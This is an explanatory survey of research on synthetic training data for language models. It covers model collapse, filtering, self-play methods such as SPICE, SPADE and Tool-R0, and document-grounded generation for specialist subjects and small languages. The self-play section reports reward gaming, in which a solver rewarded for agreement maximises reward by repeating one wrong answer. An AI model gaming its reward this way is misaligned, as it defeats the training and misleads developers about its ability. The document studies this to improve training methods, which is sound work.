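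A simpler case shows why. Suppose the models fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data, and each one generates the labels for the next batch. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the batch from round *i* makes up only about 1/*i* of the data. Its noise therefore shifts the estimate by about 1/*i*, which adds 1/*i*² to the squared error, and the total stays below a fixed multiple of the first round's error:

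1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

A large dataset does not have this effect if it is entirely synthetic. If each round replaces the data with a bigger synthetic set, the error added in round *i* falls only as 1/*i*, so the total error grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The language models also kept getting worse, though more slowly.

The "real" stories in this experiment were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The anchor could therefore be model-written text, as long as it came from outside the loop and stayed in the training data.

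Even when the error is limited, a model can lose detail or end up worse than if it had used no synthetic data. In a test with photographs of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. Because rare material can also fade without disappearing, *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the chance that a model's coverage of a rare category will fall below a set fraction of its original level. The forecast allows for coverage to recover between rounds.

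Adding new documents can fill gaps that keeping old data leaves. For example, if the first 1,000 human examples included no squash task, new pages could supply one. But new pages help only if they contain something the models have not already written. Shumailov and colleagues warn that model-generated text is spreading across the web, so a developer who collects new pages may be collecting the output of earlier models.

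### Why a filter also brings in information

The squash calculation assumes that the next model trains on everything the previous one wrote. Suppose instead that the model generates 10,000 tasks and a filter keeps 1,000 of them, including every task on an unusual subject. Squash tasks are then lost only if none of the 10,000 is about squash, so the chance of losing them falls from 37% to about 1 in 22,000. The model is the same, but the filtering rule adds information that was not in its raw output.

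If a program rejects wrong answers, the remaining data contains information from the program's checks as well as from the generator. How much information the filter adds depends on what it can check. A parser can tell whether an answer has the right format, while running code shows what the code does. A stronger judge model adds some of its own knowledge to the data, so filtering with one is partly distillation.

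Filters can also do harm, because a judge that rates familiar tasks highly will remove rare ones faster than random selection would. A filter can only choose from the generator's output, so it cannot restore squash tasks once the generator has stopped producing them.

### Five rounds of instruction tuning

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how repeated training on self-generated tasks affects aligned models. The researchers started with human-written training problems from four reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote new problems, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini supplied verified answers, and the researchers added 500 examples to the dataset. They then trained the original model afresh on all the data collected so far, so distortions could pass from round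 to round only through the data.

An average score can hide changes in individual skills, so the researchers used a method from educational testing called DINA, which assumes that each problem requires certain skills. In their version, a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly if it has every required skill and a 10% chance if it lacks even one. They used hundreds of the model's right and wrong answers to infer the probability that it had each skill.

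On GSM8K, training on accumulated synthetic data improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct at skills where it was already strong, such as problems about money, but made it worse at some of its weak skills, including algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues call this a "polarization of competence". A model that generates its own tasks presumably writes mostly tasks it already does well, so its training data contains little else. The skill estimates are rough because a language model labeled the skills each problem needs and no expert checked the labels. The researchers describe the scores as a heuristic.

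Their method, KITE, tries to counteract both halves of the pattern. The model writes new problems that target the weak skills listed in the DINA results. To avoid the most predictable wording, KITE multiplies each token's probability by its rank to the power 0.75. This increases the tenth most likely token's probability, relative to that of the most likely token, by a factor of about 5.6.

The model then answers each of 2,000 candidate problems ten times, and KITE measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers the model assigns higher probability. Near-total agreement suggests that the problem is easy or that the model is confidently wrong, while extreme disagreement suggests that the problem is too hard for the model. KITE therefore selects the 500 new examples from the middle range.

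The table gives average accuracy on the four benchmarks after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Self-Instruct | Human data only | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 71.5 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 59.2 |

The Self-Instruct models were trained on all the human data plus 2,500 synthetic examples whose answers gpt-5-mini had checked, yet every one scored below the model trained on human data alone. The extra examples must have diluted the human data or taught the model something unhelpful. Since the answers had been checked, the problem was probably the choice of tasks.

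KITE, which also used no documents, beat human data alone on all five models by a small margin of 0.7 to 1.0 points. Luo and colleagues consider the gains on GSM8K reliable and those on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Targeting weak skills was the most important component. Without it, Llama-3-8B averaged 43.2, slightly less than before training.

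In a longer test, Llama-3.2-3B kept improving for nine rounds, by smaller and smaller amounts. Luo and colleagues also cite a finding that models repeatedly tuned on their own output mostly settle into stable behaviour instead of becoming more extreme.

KITE's loop is only partly closed, because it identifies the model's weaknesses from mistakes on training problems, including human-written ones, and gets its answers from a stronger model, gpt-5-mini. Every synthetic method in the comparison had the same access to gpt-5-mini, so these answers do not explain KITE's lead over Self-Instruct, but they may explain part of its improvement over the original models.

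### Self-play with hidden documents

In self-play, where a model earns rewards for solving tasks it has set itself, the tasks can adapt after every training step, a much tighter feedback loop than in KITE. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that the model, its tasks and its scoring can adapt to one another while performance by any independent measure stagnates or declines.

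Self-play also has a problem that one-off generation does not. If the same model writes and answers the questions, it can ask only about what it knows, and any mistake in its answer key is likely to reappear in its answers. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving a single model a document when it writes questions, as the Challenger, but not when it answers them, as the Reasoner.

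Each training step works as follows:

1. A program draws a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects.
2. The Challenger writes a question about the passage and takes the correct answer from it. The question is either multiple choice or has a short answer, such as a number, so a program can check it.
3. The Reasoner answers the question eight times without the document.
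4. The Reasoner earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one.
5. The Challenger's reward depends on how evenly the Reasoner's answers split between right and wrong.
6. Both sets of rewards update the same model.

If *p* is the share of correct answers, their variance is *v* = *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the answers are correct. The Challenger's reward is

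exp(−(*v* − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The Challenger's reward is 1 when four of the Reasoner's eight answers are correct. It falls to 0.82 with two correct answers, 0.37 with one, and 0.04 when all are right or all are wrong. A question in an invalid format earns −0.1. As the Reasoner improves, questions it used to get right only some of the time become too easy, so the Challenger has to write harder ones to keep its reward.

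In one example, the source passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later, it generated a problem about an alien planet with a moon of the same size. Given the moon's distance from the planet, the Reasoner had to calculate how far away the star must be for a perfect eclipse. This requires the ratio of the star's diameter to the moon's. The answer matches the Earth–Sun distance in the passage, so it is grounded in the document even though the situation is fictional.

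To check that both roles improved, Liu and colleagues tested later versions of each against an early version of the other. The early Reasoner's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as it faced questions from later Challengers, while the success rate on the early Challenger's questions rose from 55% to 85% with later Reasoners.

The SPICE researchers compared it with three alternatives, running all the training themselves. R-Zero has the model write questions from scratch. With no answer key, it treats the model's most common answer as correct and favours questions on which about half the answers agree with it. Absolute Zero has the model write coding tasks and checks the answers by running Python. The third alternative uses a fixed Challenger, the much larger Qwen3-32B-Instruct, and trains only the Reasoner. The scores are averages over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

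| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Stronger fixed Challenger | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best with all four base models. The stronger Challenger beat both document-free self-play methods with only one base model, perhaps because it could not adapt its questions to the Reasoner's level.

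These methods differ in more than their use of documents, so a separate ablation is more informative. Qwen3-4B trained with SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Documents therefore account for 3.2 points, about 40% of the gain over the base model, and self-play without documents accounts for the rest.

The ablation does not show which property of the documents helped. Removing them takes away a source of subjects, a reliable answer key and the Challenger's information advantage at once. The single-round ablation of SynthQuestions also removed several things together. The choice of documents mattered too. Using only pages about mathematics raised the mathematics average to 53.4 but left general reasoning at 29.8, while general pages produced 44.4 and 37.0 respectively. Part of the benefit may therefore come from supplying the right subjects, which a designer could also list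 in a prompt.

Documents were also not enough without a suitable reward. Absolute Zero's reward is highest for questions that the Reasoner always gets wrong. When Liu and colleagues used this reward in SPICE and kept the documents, the score was 40.7, the same as without documents. R-Zero's reward, which also favours an even split, gave 43.6.

### Checking tasks before they enter training

Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero improves at first but declines after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of its majority-vote answer key falls from 79% to 63%. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of training tasks matters more than the design of the reward.

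The task is similar to Absolute Zero's. A proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and a solver predicts what the program will print. Qwen3-4B-Base plays both roles. A strict check, called a gate, runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and prints the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters training.

The researchers also varied how each role earned its reward. They scored the solver's answers either against the program's real output or by how many of its 16 attempts agreed with each other. The proposer always earned more for harder tasks, but they measured difficulty using either the real output or the output the proposer claimed the program would have.

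To rule out quirks of Python, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid program produces exactly one whole number. The table shows the share of correct predictions on held-out tasks.

| Gate | Proposer's difficulty measure | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
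| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

The model learned in every run with the gate on, even when both roles relied on its own judgments. Without the gate, every Python run fell almost to zero, including the one that scored both roles against real outputs.

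The runs failed for different reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its attempts agreed almost completely and were almost never correct. Scoring the solver against real outputs prevented this, but its training data filled up with programs whose output changes from run to run or depends on how Python displays a number. These programs gave the solver no stable answer to learn, so the reward became noise. The artificial language has no such programs, and solvers scored against real outputs in that language stayed close to their starting accuracy.

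Pu and colleagues highlight what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, nothing checked the answers. Under these conditions, the solver collapsed sooner with a proposer that used real outputs than with one that used its own claims. They explain that the proposer using real outputs wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on one wrong answer.

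The evidence for this finding is limited. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in speed. In the artificial language, the run whose proposer used real outputs finished higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18. The finding also does not directly apply to documents, because "grounded" here means that a computer ran the program. A closer parallel in SPICE would be a Challenger that reads a document while the Reasoner's reward ignores the answer in it. SPICE avoids this by scoring both roles against the document's answer.

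However, SPICE has no equivalent of running a program twice. It automatically checks that a question has a valid format, but not that it has one clear answer for somebody who cannot see the page. For example, "By what date must members return seed?" has a correct answer in the seed library's rules, but no Reasoner could work it out without seeing them. SPICE's reward discourages questions that the Reasoner always gets wrong, and these teach the Reasoner nothing because all its attempts earn the same reward. But an ambiguous question could still earn a high reward if the Reasoner's answers sometimes match the page.

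A gate that let through a small share of failed programs did less damage at first than having no gate. When Pu and colleagues admitted 5% of the failed programs, agreement among the solver's attempts rose well above their accuracy on the training tasks, but held-out accuracy was 0.668, close to the 0.674 under a strict gate. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 when they admitted 20%, but fell to 0.004 when they admitted 40%. A developer who watched only an average that included easier and less closely related tasks would have missed this collapse, because that average stayed near its starting value.

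In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. After 500 steps, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a strict gate. Oddly, the late leak did more harm than the same leak from the start, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

A strict gate prevented collapse but did not keep the model improving. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from tasks it had already stored, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the training data. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time, which documents could supply.

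### Documents as a source of variety

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of documents in a system where a program already determines whether an answer is right. The model writes small Python games instead of questions. Acting as the Environment Designer, it reads a document and writes a game and a hint. It then plays the game as the Reasoning Agent, with and without the hint. Every game must pass syntax and execution checks before it enters training.

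The Designer's reward depends partly on how much the hint helps. In one game, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a gap of 0.35. A large gap means the game is solvable but the agent has something to learn. The rest of the reward is higher for games that the agent wins about half the time. The Designer can also use a memory of earlier games that had large gaps.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with parts of this system removed. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and logic, and each row gives the score of the best version saved during training.

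| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
| Documents, but no Designer training or memory | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of games that GPT-5.5 wrote from documents | 53.0 |

Removing the documents reduced the gain by 4.8 points, more than half of the total. The Vendi score fell from 68 effectively distinct games per 100 to 4. At one stage, the Designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Each copy could pass the validity checks, so the checks did not prevent this repetition.

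This result is clearer evidence for variety than the SPICE ablation. The game's code determines the reward, and the document contributes only an idea, so a more accurate answer key cannot explain the difference. The model was also larger than those in the other self-play experiments.

But variety alone did not improve the score. The version with documents but no Designer training or memory produced games as varied as the full system's, at 70 per 100, yet its score ended almost ten points lower than before training. Removing only the memory lowered the score as much as removing the documents did. Although GPT-5.5 is a much stronger generator, its fixed set of games did no better than self-play without documents. The documents seem to determine what the games are about, and the memory and Designer training seem to keep them at a useful level of difficulty.

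### Self-play without documents

In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) use self-play without any source text to train small models to call software tools, for example to book a flight. A Generator writes a request, a list of available tools and the correct call, and a Solver has to produce that call.

A program draws a specification for each task instead of using a document. The specification sets the subject area, the type of conversation, the number of tools and the number of calls needed. The researchers chose the possible values and their frequencies. Like the lists of topics in one-off generation, the specifications are meant to stop the generator from repeating a few patterns.

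Much of each task is easy to check. The correct call must use a tool on the list, include every required detail, and contain only details that appear in the user's request. The Generator earns its highest difficulty reward when the Solver succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time. After each round of Generator training, the researchers had it write 10,000 candidates and kept 2,000, removing duplicates and tasks on which the Solver's answers did not consistently match the Generator's.

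Three rounds of Tool-R0 training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average score on five tool-use benchmarks from 24.85 to 47.84. The same model scored 46.06 after training on the best of four curated datasets and between 43 and 45 with the others. This is the strongest result here for generation without documents, but the training method may account for some of the lead, because Tool-R0 used reinforcement learning while training on the curated datasets used ordinary fine-tuning.

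The design of the loop had a large effect. When the Generator and Solver shared one set of weights, the score fell to 30.42, although SPICE and SPADE use a single model successfully. Freezing the Generator reduced the score to 41.65, and removing the difficulty reward reduced it to 43.54.

Larger models gained much less, with Qwen2.5-3B rising from 43.97 to 48.50. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training to five rounds, the smaller models peaked around the third and then levelled off or declined slightly, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving. They suggest that the smaller models had reached the limit of their knowledge. After three rounds of self-play, further training on one of the curated datasets produced a better model than either self-play or that dataset alone.

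## Specialist subjects, smaller languages and weaker generators

A source document should help most when the generator knows little about the subject or language. One reason to expect this is Wang and colleagues' warning that Self-Instruct's gains might be concentrated on tasks that appear often in pretraining text. Almost any model can write a reasonable question about fractions from memory, but it has seen far less text about a rare enzyme, or in Icelandic. The advantage of using documents should shrink as generators get stronger.

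### Specialist questions from retrieved pages

*CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find documents that suit a particular task. A user writes 8 or 32 examples, each with a passage resembling good web text, a question or instruction about it, and the correct output. A program converts the examples into embeddings and uses them to search 383 million documents from a web crawl, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and WikiHow. It selects half of the documents for their similarity to individual examples and half for their similarity to the average of all the examples.

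Mistral 7B Instruct, a small aligned model, then receives one document and three of the examples and writes a similar task. A filter removes near-copies. The student is the base version of the same model, so no stronger model contributes.

Adding generated questions steadily improved the student. Between tuning on only the 32 handwritten examples and tuning with 25,000 generated ones, its score rose from 65.7% to 80.4% in biology, from 39.1% to 48.0% in medicine and from 55.3% to 62.1% in common sense. In all three subjects it matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct, the model that generated its training questions. A student is unlikely to outperform its generator by imitation alone, so the documents probably helped, although training on the test's multiple-choice format may also have raised its scores.

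Ziegler and colleagues ran Self-Instruct from the same eight examples for comparison. It sometimes matched CRAFT with 100 or 500 generated questions, but with 5,000 or 25,000, CRAFT led in every case except common sense at 25,000. That exception fits the prediction, because a model is most likely to have everyday knowledge without a document. Self-Instruct's scores also varied more when the starting examples were changed, with an average standard deviation of 4.31 points, compared with 1.57 for CRAFT.

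One of the Self-Instruct questions the researchers print gives the absence of a cell wall as a characteristic of prokaryotic cells, though most prokaryotes have one. Another has two correct options. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common such errors are.

Human-curated data did better on the question-answering tests that came with it. A model trained on 1,192 biology questions from online learning platforms scored 92.7% on the matching test, 12 points above CRAFT. Part of that lead may come from overlap between the human training and test questions, which was 16.6% on a measure of shared five-word sequences, compared with less than 0.4% for CRAFT. On four other biology tests, the model trained on human data averaged 65.8% and CRAFT averaged 66.5%. Those tests have 100 to 310 questions each, and CRAFT led on three of them by only two or three questions,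 so the result is best read as a tie. Overlap explains less in medicine, where it was only 1.1% and the model trained on human data still scored higher.

In summarisation, CRAFT beat the human data by 46 points in a judge model's preferences. But the human summaries are news highlights in clipped headline style, while CRAFT's are in full prose, so the gap may simply reflect a bias towards prose in the judge's scoring.

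More documents did not always help. For recipes, the student model got worse as the dataset grew from 32 examples to 25,000, apparently because the search ran out of relevant pages. One generated salad recipe starts with greens and ends with a scoop of ice cream. The student still did better than one trained on human-written recipes. For a subject with few good pages, the search would presumably run out much sooner.

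### Specialist questions from the model's memory

*DS²-Instruct* starts with only a task description. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct uses it to list 50 keywords, then repeatedly adds concepts a learner would need first and advanced topics that build on them. The model then writes questions about single keywords or pairs at different levels of thinking, from recalling a definition to designing something new. It answers each question five times, and the pipeline keeps the question if at least three answers agree.

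The method uses documents, though it needs no specialist collection. A search program retrieves passages from scientific papers, court opinions, Wikipedia and other public sources, and the model extracts any keywords it had missed. The passages contribute only subjects, as do the web pages behind Neurograf. In an ablation on four of the tests, even this limited use of documents helped.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 6,000 examples per subject. Self-Instruct used the same generator, with human-written seed questions for each field.

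| Test | Untuned | Self-Instruct | DS²-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance exams | 53.7 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| Questions on biomedical abstracts | 60.3 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| Medical exams | 48.4 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 26.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Logic | 32.8 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 72.4 | 78.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 49.4 | 53.7 | 60.1 |

DS²-Instruct beats Self-Instruct by about 6.5 points in mathematics but by only around two in finance and medicine. On graduate science, the student scored barely above chance with either method. Mathematics needs few new facts, and choosing better tasks also fixed Magpie's weak arithmetic and accounted for much of the benefit of SynthQuestions' mathematics pages. Choosing better tasks is less effective when the generator lacks the necessary knowledge. The agreement filter may worsen the knowledge gap,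 since it removes questions the model answers inconsistently and keeps those it answers consistently but wrongly.

The measured gains for two other students were far larger, but much of the improvement probably came from practice with the answer format. An untuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 9.8% on the finance exams, well below chance, so it must often have failed to produce a valid answer. Its GSM8K score rose from 12.6% to 58.3%, but Jiang and colleagues had measured 56.2% for a closely related base model with no tuning.

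DS²-Instruct was compared only with other methods that generate data without source documents, so how close it comes to a document-based method is unknown. Its medical results can't be compared with CRAFT's, which come from a different exam, student model and generator. CRAFT found usable biology and medical pages in public collections, which weakens one of the arguments for DS²-Instruct, that specialist documents are often proprietary or unavailable.

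### Code fragments as seeds

Programming is an easier subject for a generator because models are trained on a lot of code. Documents should therefore matter less for accuracy here, but they could still add variety. Code Alpaca, an early dataset, applied Self-Instruct to programming with 21 seed tasks. To avoid relying on so narrow a set of seeds, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced OSS-Instruct in *Magicoder*. This method gives a model 1 to 15 consecutive lines from a real program and prompts it to write a new problem inspired by them, along with a solution.

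The fragment can be small. In one case, a few lines that import software libraries led to a task about training an agent to control an electric motor. The model writes the whole solution, so the fragment serves the same purpose as the web page in SynthQuestions.

*Magicoder* also tests training on the documents directly. Wei and colleagues extracted 75,000 comment-function pairs from the same files and trained CodeLlama-Python-7B to write each function from its comment. The model's score on HumanEval+, a set of Python problems with thorough automatic tests, stayed at 34.1%, and its average on six other programming languages fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. Training on the same number of OSS-Instruct examples raised the scores to 55.5% and 37.8%. Real comments often describe their functions poorly, so here too human-written answers were of little use when the requests didn't fit them.

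*How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (2024) compares instruction datasets by training the same base model, Llama-3-8B, on each. On HumanEval, the model scored 30.5% with Code Alpaca and 54.3% with OSS-Instruct, though OSS-Instruct has almost four times as many examples. It scored 68.3% with an Evol-Instruct dataset for code, but that dataset contained tasks close to the test problems. With those tasks removed, the model scored 65.9%. On LiveCodeBench, which uses newer problems, it scored nearly the same with the cleaned dataset (13.0%) as with OSS-Instruct (12.8%).

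That pattern suggests that some leakage remained after the cleaning. *RefineCoder* (2025) likewise reports severe leakage in several evolved code datasets and none in OSS-Instruct. Starting from arbitrary fragments of real programs seems to help prevent a generator from reproducing test problems it may have memorised. A simple comparison of HumanEval scores would not show this advantage.

Later work combines the approaches. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) uses documents to get a wide range of seeds and fully synthetic generation to add volume. It starts with 1.43 million OSS-Instruct tasks and about 25,000 algorithm questions, then expands them into 5 million Python examples with Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct. Using both methods worked better than using either alone, and larger seed sets produced better student models.

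### Smaller languages

A generator with weak Icelandic lacks facts and may also be unable to write a natural sentence. In *Synthetic Instruction Generation for Low-Resource Nordic Languages*, Stenlund, Simonsen and colleagues (2026) tuned a small model in four Nordic languages, once with human-written instructions and once with synthetic ones. Native speakers rated the two versions about equally in the larger languages, but the quality of the responses dropped sharply in Icelandic.

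The names of the study's datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, show that the researchers made the synthetic version by applying Magpie to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in Danish, Swedish, Norwegian Bokmål and Icelandic. A second model wrote the answers, probably DeepSeek-V3-0324, whose name matches the label "V3-0324". The Icelandic dataset had the most pairs of the four, about 16,000, so a shortage of examples did not cause the failure.

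Neither version used source documents, and a model wrote the answers in both, so the experiment tests only the effect of who writes the requests. It can't show whether Icelandic web pages would have helped. The result does fit the first half of the prediction, that generation from memory fails where the generator lacks knowledge.

In *Reformulate and Create, Don't Translate* (Simonsen, Stenlund and colleagues, 2026), native speakers adapted English prompts to local circumstances or wrote new ones. In blind comparisons, people found the adapted prompts more natural and easier to understand than synthetic ones. The difference was clearest in Icelandic and Faroese and smaller in Danish.

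Developers working on other small languages often turn to documents:

- For Luxembourgish, which about 600,000 people speak, *LuxIT* (2025) describes 59,242 pairs that DeepSeek-R1 generated from news and Wikipedia articles.
- For Tajik, *Soro* (2026) describes 40,000 examples that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated from school textbooks, Wikipedia and other local sources. Native speakers checked several hundred for accuracy, natural wording and traces of other languages.
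- For Thai, Pengpun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024), in *Seed-Free Synthetic Data Generation Framework for Instruction-Tuning LLMs*, had a model propose topics and then write tasks from matching Wikipedia passages. With 5,000 of these tasks, their model was competitive with Thai models that had trained on hundreds of thousands.

These projects show that the approach is practical, but a local page gives the generator local facts and vocabulary without teaching it the language's grammar. If the generator writes the answer in its own words, the student will still be trained on its mistakes. Backtranslation might suit smaller languages better, because its answers would come from native speakers.

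*LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (2024) concludes that models were too weak to write Alpaca-style data directly in Võro, Livonian or Komi. The researchers instead translated 1,000 existing examples into each language, which carries over the subjects and assumptions of the original data.

Text in the language can also help at an earlier stage. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tests combinations of Basque text, synthetic instructions and different starting models, with 1,680 people judging the results. Basque text was essential, and synthetic instructions were good enough to produce robust models. A developer with little native text might therefore gain more by training on it directly than by turning it into questions.

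Scores in small languages also need more caution than scores in English. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) analyses errors in Icelandic tests and reports clear differences between those written or translated by people and those produced by models or machine translation. A student model could lose marks because the test is faulty, so the native-speaker ratings in the Nordic study are especially valuable.

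### Weaker generators

Self-Instruct originally used GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In *Ensemble-Instruct* (2023), Lee, Sultan and colleagues repeated the method with open models of 20 and 40 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student model on each dataset and measured ROUGE-L on the 119 research tasks from the original Self-Instruct test.

| Generator and method | Examples | ROUGE-L |
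|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3, Self-Instruct | 82,612 | 34.4 |
| Falcon-40B, Self-Instruct | 38,624 | 25.6 |
| Falcon-40B, simpler prompts | 30,537 | 34.4 |
| Falcon-40B, simpler prompts and a vote with two tuned models | 26,701 | 37.1 |
| Two 20B models, Self-Instruct | 24,984 | 28.5 |
| Two 20B models, simpler prompts | 25,660 | 33.6 |
| Two 20B models, simpler prompts and a vote with two tuned models | 18,218 | 38.3 |

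The smaller generators had particular trouble inventing an input and an output together. With the original recipe, about 84% of the examples from the 20-billion-parameter models needed no input, compared with 44% in the GPT-3 dataset. Lee and colleagues generated tasks with and without inputs separately, using prompts that showed only examples of the relevant kind. This change alone made Falcon's data as good as GPT-3's, with fewer than half as many examples.

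The gain from voting is less certain. For each task, two additional models wrote an answer, and a program kept one of the two most similar of the three answers. The instruction-tuned models used for voting had already trained on data from the benchmark's own collection, and two of them scored 73.0 and 77.5 on the test without further training. Part of the gain may therefore come from those models' familiarity with the test, not only from better answers. When the additional answers came from untuned models, the score fell slightly, to 32.9. On 252 everyday tasks, the full method raised one student model's score only from 21.6 to 22.1, and another's from 17.4 to 21.5.

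The 2023 result isn't a general rule about model size. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fifth the size of Falcon-40B, generated all of Magpie-Air, and CRAFT needed only a 7-billion-parameter generator. In 2026, Tool-R0 improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model with tasks the model generated for itself. Newer small models are trained on far more text, and many are extensively instruction-tuned.

Recent small generators can write useful instruction data if the method suits them, but the plain Self-Instruct recipe has remained weak. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, it produced far less useful data than Magpie did, and in KITE's experiments it left small models performing slightly worse than human data alone did.

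Documents seem to make up for some of a generator's weakness. Wei and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, generate 20,000 OSS-Instruct examples. Mixtral scored 39.6% on HumanEval+, but CodeLlama trained on these examples reached 55.5%, the same as with the full dataset of 75,000 from a stronger generator. Wei and colleagues suggest that the code fragments helped Mixtral write better solutions, and that the training activated abilities CodeLlama already had from its pretraining on code. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't test Mixtral without the fragments. The SynthQuestions ablation is better evidence that documents help, because a small model with pages outperformed a much larger one without them.

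### How far these cases generalise

The prediction is about how a subject's rarity and the generator's strength interact, so a proper test has to vary both. A researcher could sort subjects by how often they appear in pretraining text, have one generator write questions on each with and without a page, and then repeat this with a weaker generator. If the prediction is right, removing the page should do the most harm when the subject is rare and the generator is weaker. CRAFT comes closest to this design, but it used one main generator, and its subjects are well covered on the English-language web.

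Researchers also tend to choose subjects that already have tests. Medicine and finance have public exams, but a generator may have seen these in training, and multiple-choice questions test recognising an answer more than writing one. A company's internal procedures or a seed library's rules have no public exam, and the generator has never seen them. The argument for documents is strongest for such subjects, because without them the model can only guess at the rules.

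Results for small students may not carry over to large ones either. In the *DS²-Instruct* experiments, the benefit of specialist data shrank as the student grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Source documents are also scarce in the smallest languages, where they are most needed. People have published so little in Livonian that generators are weak in it and there are few documents to work from.
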